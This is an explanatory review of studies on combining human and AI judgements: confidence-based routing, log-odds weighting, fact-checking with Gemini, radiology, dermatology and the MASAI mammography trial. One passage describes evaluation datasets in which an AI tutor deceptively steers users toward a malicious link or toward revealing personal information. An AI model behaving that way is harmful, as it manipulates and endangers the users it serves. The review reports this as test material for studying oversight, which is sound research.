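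With equal weights of 1, the insurance clerk's 70% for "yes" and the AI's 65% for "no" combine to 56% for "yes". If past claims show that the clerk's confidence should get a weight of only 0.6, the weighted sum of log-odds is 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.62 = −0.11. The chance of "yes" falls to 47%, so the combined answer changes to "no". The company can learn this weight only from claims that both the clerk and the AI answered, the joint record that the no-free-lunch theorem shows is necessary.

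Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on BrainBench, where the task is to tell a published neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. They used 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered, 503 judgements by neuroscientists, and three versions of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. Each model picked the version whose wording it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

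The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, less often than the models, but adding a neuroscientist improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. When the researchers combined the answers without the confidence values, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. So a less accurate person can help a more accurate AI, but in this task only when the program took the person's confidence into account.

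All seven teams won, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent wins would be, because they all used the same human judgements on the same 100 abstracts. A lucky set of judgements would have helped every team at once. The researchers also chose models that were not much better than people, because a far better model would have left little for a human to add. The result therefore can't show that people would improve a 2026 model on the same task.

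On Steyvers and colleagues' noisy photographs, adding a human helped again, but confidence made no difference to teams that included a human. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where dropping both confidence signals led to a seven-point loss at the highest noise level. Part of the explanation may be that many of the new teams had three members and, unlike pairs, could settle a disagreement by majority without any confidence numbers.

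### Who should hand over to whom

Combining answers does not save work, because the clerk still has to judge every claim. Routing each claim to either the AI or the clerk does. The AI can keep the claims where its confidence is high and pass the rest to the clerk, or the clerk can keep the claims she is sure of and pass the rest to the AI.

The second arrangement depends on people's confidence in their own answers, which is often a weaker signal than the AI's confidence. In figures published by Xu and colleagues, whose threshold rules barely improved on GPT-5-mini alone, the confidence of human majorities had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.250 from putting 50% on every answer. Recalibration improved it to 0.222. The AI's recalibrated confidence scored 0.174, compared with 0.214 for a constant guess at its average accuracy. Relative to these constant guesses, recalibrated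 confidence reduced squared error by about 19% for the AI and 11% for the people.

In Yáñez and colleagues' study, neuroscientists were right on 63.2% of their low-confidence judgements, 66.5% of their moderate-confidence ones and 81.9% of their high-confidence ones. If an AI were right 80% of the time whatever the expert's confidence, an expert who kept only her high-confidence cases and handed over the rest would raise overall accuracy from the AI's 80% to 80.5%. That gain would disappear if the AI were also better on the cases she finds easy, which is likely.

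A person who uses her own judgement to decide whether to delegate a case must estimate both her own chance of being right and the AI's before she sees its answer. Assigning cases with a program that uses the AI's confidence is easier, because it requires only an estimate of how often people succeed when the AI is unsure, which past cases can provide.

The number of cases the AI should keep depends on the people who handle the rest. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), 800 online participants assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital, aiming to maximise the number who would turn up. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each. An algorithm first fixed the assignments with the highest predicted attendance, and the participant had two minutes to place the remaining 5 to 20 patients.

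To find the best split, the researchers replayed the recorded results through a program that favours splits that have worked well but keeps testing those it has seldom tried. The best split left 18 of the 20 patients to the human. It beat both the algorithm alone and people who placed all 20. Those people did slightly worse at the end, perhaps because the task had become too much for two minutes.

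The size of the human share can't be generalised to other AI, because the researchers gave participants accurate attendance predictions and the algorithm inaccurate ones. The differences between participants are more informative. The ideal was to leave all the patients to the best 40% of participants, but only 15 to the middle 20%. A single cutoff for a whole office would therefore suit some clerks badly. However, the researchers grouped participants using the same results they then analysed, which exaggerates the contrast.

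AI agents can also decide when to hand over to a person without following a fixed rule. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a language model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the model decided on every turn whether to move its own figure or have the person move theirs. Three models that could solve such mazes alone nearly always moved their own figure when its route was as short as the person's or shorter. When the person's route was two steps shorter, these models gave the person the first move in 78 to 83% of games. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, divided moves in much the same way whichever figure had the shorter route.

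Four of the researchers played the human role, and the models could work out from the map who was better placed. A claim file seldom shows a clerk's advantage so clearly. The weak model's behaviour is still a useful warning that an agent that often asks for help may be bad at the task and no better than other agents at judging when a person could do it.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

The most detailed routing study is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It cites Fügener and colleagues (2022) as earlier evidence that delegating by confidence can classify images more accurately than the AI alone. In its own task, which was closer to current use, raters assessed whether each of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict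 served as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 per sentence. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence, which therefore ranged from 50 to 100%. Its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

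The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters who worked without it were right 75.1% of the time individually, and the majority of about five raters per sentence was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority figure.)

The team then applied a single cutoff of 62% confidence. The AI decided every sentence above it, and the human majority decided the other 280. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's alone. The gain came entirely from those 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. As a result, about 30 more sentences were decided correctly, or 1.6% of the total.

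People could not have raised accuracy much further at that cutoff. Even if they had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%, because the AI was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it kept, and people had no chance to correct those high-confidence errors.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff because it was among the best on these same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% is probably somewhat optimistic. A range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI, so the gain is unlikely to depend on one lucky cutoff. But they did not choose a cutoff on one set of sentences and test it on another, as a company would have to do before using the rule on new cases.

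### What to show the people who get the hard cases

Routing leaves people with the cases on which the AI is least reliable, and they might still want its help. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a different group of raters, while a tenth group worked alone. Each group had about 70 raters. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The ninth group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

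These raters saw only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main analysis covers the 280 at or below 62%. The table shows how often individual raters were right. The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
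| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and were the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy significantly. A web page that the AI has misread may still contain the answer, so a rater who sees the quotation without the verdict can read it correctly.

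Showing raters search results alone made almost no difference to their score, which was 68.7%. Raters shown the opposing arguments scored 64.9%, and may have ignored them because the display was so long. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence number also over-relied on the AI. On the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people who worked alone (p = 0.042). The same comparison for raters who saw only the verdict narrowly missed significance (p just over 0.05). The two groups' results were so similar that the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that the number made the verdict more persuasive.

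The display was also not a fair test of confidence numbers, because every sentence these raters judged had a low or middling number. The numbers did reflect the AI's uncertainty, and a typical one read "low (65%)". But without high-confidence cases for comparison, they were little help in telling the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong. The experiment does show that a low number beside the AI's verdict was not enough to stop people from following it.

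### More practice, less benefit from help

To see what the quotations could add to routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings, about six per sentence, from people who saw them. The majority rating was now correct for 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

The quotations probably did not produce all of the two-point improvement. The 89.3% used ratings from the first round, when the raters were new to the task, and the 91.3% came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice could have produced much of the improvement.

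A final round ran all the groups at the same time, with the same pool of practised raters and all 1,918 sentences, to make the comparison fairer. People who worked alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. The next table gives the accuracy of the AI and the human majority together, with the same 62% cutoff.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
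| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Full output without confidence | 89.3% |
| Full output with confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations now gave almost no benefit, and the full display with confidence made raters less accurate. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters who saw that display were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. The display without confidence did not differ significantly from working alone, but accuracy differed little between the two displays, so here too the confidence number may not be the cause of the harm.

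Unlike the raters in the earlier round, these raters saw sentences at every level of confidence. They could have learned to discount the AI when its confidence was low, but there is no sign that they did. They may have got into the habit of agreeing with it because it was right on most sentences.

Routing helped throughout. With practised raters, it added 2.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy even when the raters were shown nothing from the AI. But it required several people per sentence, with five or more raters in the first round and between three and four in the last. An office with one clerk per claim would gain less; with one practised rater per uncertain sentence, accuracy was 89.7%.

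### Nine datasets and a gain of four questions

Xu and colleagues, who include Rishub Jain from the Google DeepMind study, asked whether the result holds beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some datasets tested expert science, logic or understanding of a long story. Others required a web search, and three consisted of conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers dropped one dataset from the routing tests because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of its questions.

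The model answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five online participants also answered each question, and the analysis used up to three of their answers. The researchers used 40% of the questions to recalibrate the model's and participants' confidence and choose the cutoffs, then measured accuracy on the other 952. Testing on separate questions avoids the upward bias in Jain and colleagues' figures. The researchers compared four rules, three of which use the participant's confidence as well as the model's.

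| Rule | The human majority decides when | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | the AI's confidence is below the cutoff | 69.2% |
| Two cutoffs | the AI's confidence is below one cutoff and the human's is above another | 69.3% |
| Cutoff and comparison | the AI's confidence is below the cutoff and no higher than the human's | 69.3% |
| Comparison only | the AI's confidence is no higher than the human's | not reported for all 952 |

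The AI alone scored 68.9%, so the best rules produced four more correct answers out of 952 questions. Three of those came from the web search dataset and one from the science questions. On the other six datasets, the best rules did no better than the AI. Using the human's confidence as well as the AI's added one correct answer.

One reason is that there was little to gain. Only the human majority was right on 8.9% of the questions, and even a rule that identified all of them would have scored about 78%.

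Finding them was the other difficulty. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers quite well, with an AUROC of about 0.80, when the researchers pooled many kinds of question. But pooling can inflate the AUROC, as it can for an agent's forecasts of its own success. The rules mostly used a separate cutoff for each dataset, so they depended on how well confidence separated right and wrong answers within each one.

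The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating confidence on the three deception datasets, and none did better than chance (every AUROC was close to 0.50). Unfortunately, deception is also where people and the AI differed most in what they noticed. In one of these datasets, an AI tutor tries to get its user to do something unsafe or improper. People tended to catch social manipulation, such as steering the user towards revealing someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. In that dataset, assigning cases by type of threat might work better than assigning them by confidence, but nobody has tested such a rule on new cases.

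The study was also too small to detect such a small gain. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect an improvement like the one in Jain and colleagues' study, but only 952 were left for the final test. They estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Their result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a modest one.

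### Helping people with the questions the AI finds hard

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways to help people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation but no confidence number. On the 122 such questions in the final test, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. As in the fact-checking study, people gained mostly by adopting the AI's right answers, which the AI could have supplied alone.

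The second method assigned parts of each question, rather than whole questions, to people or the AI. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People supplied answers where its confidence was below 80%, and the model then put together a final answer. The method suited questions that require a chain of separate facts. On 20 web search questions, it answered 55% correctly, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI.

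The approach failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about matters such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Confidence can direct a person only to questions on the list, so it could not direct anyone to the missing one.

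### Why the two studies differ

Routing added 1.6 points in the first round of the fact-checking study and 0.4 in the study of many tasks. The gains differed mainly because of the results on the cases where the AI was least sure. These cases are the 280 sentences at or below the cutoff in the fact-checking study and, in the study of many tasks, the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence in each dataset.

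| | Fact-checks | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| With routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In both studies the AI was much less accurate when it was less confident. In the fact-checking study, people's accuracy fell by only 9 points on those cases, which left them more accurate than the AI. In the other study, people's accuracy started much lower and fell by about 15 points, which left them slightly less accurate than the AI. As in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, giving people the cases the AI is unsure about doesn't help if they find those cases at least as hard as the AI does.

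The tasks explain much of this. An ordinary person with a search engine can check whether phosphorus feeds algae, but can't easily answer a graduate-level chemistry question, even when the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues recruited no experts, and they expect that experts could change the results on such questions.

Their web search dataset is the closest match to Jain and colleagues' task, and routing produced the same 1.6-point gain on it. GPT-5-mini answered 86.7% of those questions correctly, close to the fact-checker's 87.7%, and routing raised this to 88.3%. The gain is only three questions out of 180, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the similar results suggest that the small overall gain comes from adding tasks that don't suit routing, not from a failure to repeat the first result.

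Pooling more raters' judgements per case and choosing the cutoff on the reported data also favoured the fact-checking study. Each probably matters less than the difference in what people could do with the hard cases.

Before it builds anything, an insurance company can test whether its clerks do better than the AI on claims where the AI is unsure. It can take a sample of past claims of this kind for which the right answer is now known, and have clerks answer them without seeing what the AI said. Jain and colleagues needed only 280 such cases to show that people were ahead of the AI by 11 points. If the clerks do no better than the AI on the company's sample, no cutoff on the AI's confidence will help.

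## Evidence from clinicians and from systems in use

Most participants in the display experiments were online workers or students with little training in the task and little at stake. Radiologists, by contrast, have years of practice and often have information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history. Some screening programmes already use an AI's number to decide how many radiologists look at a scan, so there are also results from real patients.

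### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. For each possible condition, they moved a slider to give the chance that the patient had it, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

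The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. These probabilities are risk scores, so values near 0% or 100% indicate high confidence and values near 50% indicate low confidence. Every radiologist worked with and without each kind of information. One group of 33 read the same 60 patients' cases in all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

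Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad types of finding, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

The AI CheXpert was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, the gap between their own probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdict, and they took 4% longer per patient. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the verdict.

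Seeing the AI's confidence didn't improve accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment either, but people there had little to add to the AI's answers. In the radiology study, a statistical combination of the radiologists' unaided estimates and the AI's was more accurate than either alone, so the radiologists could have improved with the AI's help but didn't.

The average combines gains and losses. The probabilities helped when they were below 20% and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who were unsure beforehand and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. No group saw only a yes or no from CheXpert, so the experiment can't show whether that would be better or worse than a probability.

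### Evidence counted too little and counted twice

Because some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how its probabilities changed their minds. The formula that fitted best is a weighted version of the log-odds rule:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.88 × log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) + 0.26 × [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

Here *p* is the probability of the condition that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's number, *h* is the probability she reports without seeing it, *a* is the probability based on the AI's number alone, and *q* is the share of all patients who have the condition. If the radiologist and the AI had independent evidence, both weights should be 1. By that standard, the weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little influence, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

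The part in square brackets contains another mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call *signal dependence neglect*. That part compares the AI's number with the figure for an average patient, as if the radiologist had not yet seen the X-ray. But she and the AI are using the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps. Versions of the formula that allowed for the overlap fitted the radiologists' answers much less well.

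This error can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, she puts this patient's chance at 50%, and the AI's number implies 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the formula raises her estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually gives more than 30% to patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, then 30% is weak evidence against the condition, and her estimate should fall below 50%. Full weight on the AI would have raised it to 79%, so giving the AI too little weight makes her error smaller here.

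In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The table groups the readings by how an estimate changes if the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent.

| Treating the AI's evidence as independent moves the estimate | Share of readings | Observed effect of showing the AI's probability |
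|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the verdict |
| The right way, but further than it should | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| The wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The three effects almost exactly cancel out when weighted by how common they are. Automation neglect alone could not have produced the losses, because someone who only gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough.

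Forty-eight percent of the radiologists did better on average with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with better calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This fits the laboratory evidence that self-confidence matters.

### Giving each X-ray to the radiologist or the AI

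Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray, given the AI's probability: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see that probability. They set the cost of the radiologist's time at $10 and tried many values for the cost of a missed diagnosis.

For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the radiologists' share grows to 51%, and they should read most of those cases without seeing the AI's probability. When that probability is below 20%, the AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees it. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its probability. The most accurate split makes fewer costly mistakes than having radiologists read everything, and saves about half the cost of their time.

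People did better than the AI where it was unsure, which is also what made routing work in the fact-checking study. But the split was calculated from recorded readings, and no hospital has tried it. Radiologists might read X-rays differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was unsure about. The calculation also handles one condition at a time, and the AI may be sure that a patient's lungs are healthy but unsure about the heart.

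The case against showing the AI's probability depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, the best policy would show them the probability far more often. They had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and about 60% had used AI tools in their work, so brief familiarity was evidently not enough to prevent the mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues did not test longer training aimed at these two mistakes.

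### Skin lesions

Dermatologists have had more success with displayed probabilities. In a 2020 experiment by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions while seeing AI output in one of several formats. A probability for each possible diagnosis helped them more than a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* notes that clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. The least experienced clinicians gained most. But when the researchers made the AI's output faulty, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

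Expertise therefore gives only partial protection. An expert can overrule a mistake that looks wrong, but a faulty system can give a high probability to a plausible mistake, and nothing on the screen shows that the number is unreliable.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a test of PanDerm, a newer AI for skin images, which also showed clinicians probabilities for several diagnoses. The 41 clinicians sorted pigmented lesions into seven classes and were right 69% of the time unaided and 80% with PanDerm's help. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so the clinicians could have done as well by always accepting its top answer. The least skilled improved by 17% and the most skilled by 6%, as one would expect if the AI mainly supplied answers the clinicians lacked.

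Both experiments used preselected pictures. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, points out that clinicians see unselected lesions in imperfect light, and that public image collections contain too few pictures of darker skin, on which diagnosis tends to be less accurate. Confidence numbers calibrated on such a collection may be miscalibrated in the clinic.

Systems in use can also hide the probabilities a doctor needs. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that reached specialist clinics after an AI had assessed them. The AI caught most cancers, but the diagnosis it presented matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. One likely reason is that developers set such systems to err on the side of safety. A lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma may reach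 the dermatologist labelled "melanoma". The 5% risk is a sensible reason to refer the patient, but the label misrepresents what the AI's calculation implies. Displaying the risk would let the dermatologist distinguish this lesion from one with a 95% chance of being a melanoma, although nobody in the study saw such a display.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

Designers of medical AI could instead show doctors how the AI did on earlier cases like the current one, as *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The recommendation is based on an experiment with 272 people in which this information improved decisions but a statement of the AI's overall accuracy did not.

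The original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of American adults who were not doctors. The team recruited them on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They used census data on Californians to guess whether each person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice profiles, they judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

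The researchers produced the similar-case figure by training a second program, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by facts such as age and education, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right in the relevant group. That share is also an estimate of the chance that the AI's answer is right, so the experiment compared two confidence numbers that were calculated and labeled differently.

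| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |

People shown the ordinary confidence number did at least as well as people shown the similar-case figure. Both groups were significantly more accurate than people without the AI, but the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so people who saw only the AI's answer are a fairer comparison. Judging from the spread of scores, the 3.5-point gain over that answer-only group from showing confidence is at the edge of significance, and the 2.5-point gain from showing similar cases could be due to chance.

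This is still one of the few experiments in which people saw the same answers with and without a confidence number and those who saw the number did better. They narrowly beat the AI's score of 80%. Unaided people scored only two points below the AI, a much smaller gap than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so people had more room to correct the AI here.

The researchers chose the cases so that the AI showed low confidence on four of its eight errors, which gave a useful warning, and misleadingly high confidence on the other four. The next table shows the odds of following the AI, relative to those of people who saw only its answer, where 1 means no difference.

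| Situation | Confidence shown | Similar-case accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, low number | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI wrong, high number | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Gurney and colleagues write that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, people who saw that figure followed such answers more often than people who saw no number and less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the latter difference was not significant. A hospital can't choose between the two numbers based on this experiment, and would want to test doctors anyway.

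### Routing in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether programmes could use an AI's score to decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI-supported procedure or to standard double reading.

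In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were to switch on only after a first look. They had instructions to call back every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

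The score's makers set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. It is not a probability or a confidence number, and 10 out of 10 is far from certainty. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) gives the results by score for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI's score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
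|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Screening found 85% of its cancers in the 7% of women who scored 10, but it found cancer in only one in 14 of those women. These figures probably overstate slightly how well the score predicts cancer, because scans that scored 10 got a second reader, and both readers knew the score.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are found before the next screening or within two years.

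| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers than double reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. It had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so this does not establish a reduction. The researchers had decided in advance that a 20% increase would be too many. The confidence interval excludes an increase that large, so the procedure was no worse than double reading by their standard.

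Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The AI group had 23 more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, though none of this increase was in the least aggressive grade. It also had 53 more invasive cancers, most of them small and not yet in the lymph nodes, when treatment works best.

### What the MASAI score did, and what it can't tell us about display

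MASAI tested a package of routing, a visible score, marks on the image and an instruction to call back the women at highest risk. No group had the routing without the rest, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of seeing the score.

Routing clearly reduced the number of readings, but it is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found. More than 90% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and an earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader detects slightly more cancers (0.44 per 1,000 women). The extra detections therefore probably came from something the radiologists saw or were told. The marks are an obvious candidate because they show radiologists where to look.

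The researchers also expected the score itself to help, so they deliberately showed it. They hoped radiologists would be slower to flag a scan when they knew cancer was rare among the scans they were reading, and quicker when they knew it was common. Hiding the score would not have removed this influence entirely, because the single and double readings were in separate worklists. A radiologist who opened the double-reading list already knew that the AI had rated those scans as risky. Any routing system that people understand reveals some of the AI's confidence.

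Among the first 40,000 women, the radiologists called back only 189 (39%) of the 490 in the top 1%, despite the instruction. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. If the radiologists had called back all 490, at least 300 more women would have had further tests. Here, showing experts a number they felt free to overrule did not lead to many false alarms, whatever it contributed to finding cancers.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's output from the radiologists while they read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan, and how any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study and a Hungarian one, one radiologist with AI found 4 to 5% more cancers than two without it. They suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may be partly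 because its radiologists saw the AI's output as they read. The studies also used different software, so the comparison can't confirm this, but it does justify a trial.

In MASAI the AI never decided a case alone. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and others described in 2023, would let the AI decide some cases. It learns from past cases when to accept the AI's reading and when to rely on the clinicians'. On old mammograms from a British screening programme, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the radiologists had made those readings in their normal work, before any such rule existed. The results therefore show how much a rule could gain if people kept reading exactly as before. Unlike MASAI, the test did not measure what radiologists do when using the system.

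### Gaps in the field evidence

MASAI took place at one reading unit, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Results from elsewhere make it less likely that the benefit was specific to that unit. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's national programme after it introduced AI, while false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial and, like MASAI, both introduced the AI as a package, so they add little evidence about the value of showing a number.

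A trial could answer that question by routing every scan the same way, mixing the worklists, and showing the score to a random half of the radiologists. It could also record how sure each radiologist was before seeing the score. The published MASAI results don't include this, so we can't tell from them whether combining the radiologist's confidence with the AI's would have worked better than the cutoff at 10.

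It is also unclear how radiologists change with experience. Screening with the AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women in the trial, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as they saw the results of follow-up tests, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show any change. Radiologists soon learn whether a woman they called back had cancer, but may not find out for two years about a woman they did not call back. Lång and colleagues warn that a good safety record could make radiologists rely on the AI too much over time. Software updates could also change what a score means without radiologists changing how they use it.

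The systems in these studies were also image classifiers. If an office uses a language model that gives percentages in a few round values, with fluent reasons beside them, its staff may not treat those numbers the way Swedish radiologists treated a risk score. The insurance company could test this more easily than a hospital could. It could send the same claims to its clerks under the same rule, show the AI's percentage to a random half of the clerks, and compare the two groups' decisions once the right answers were known.
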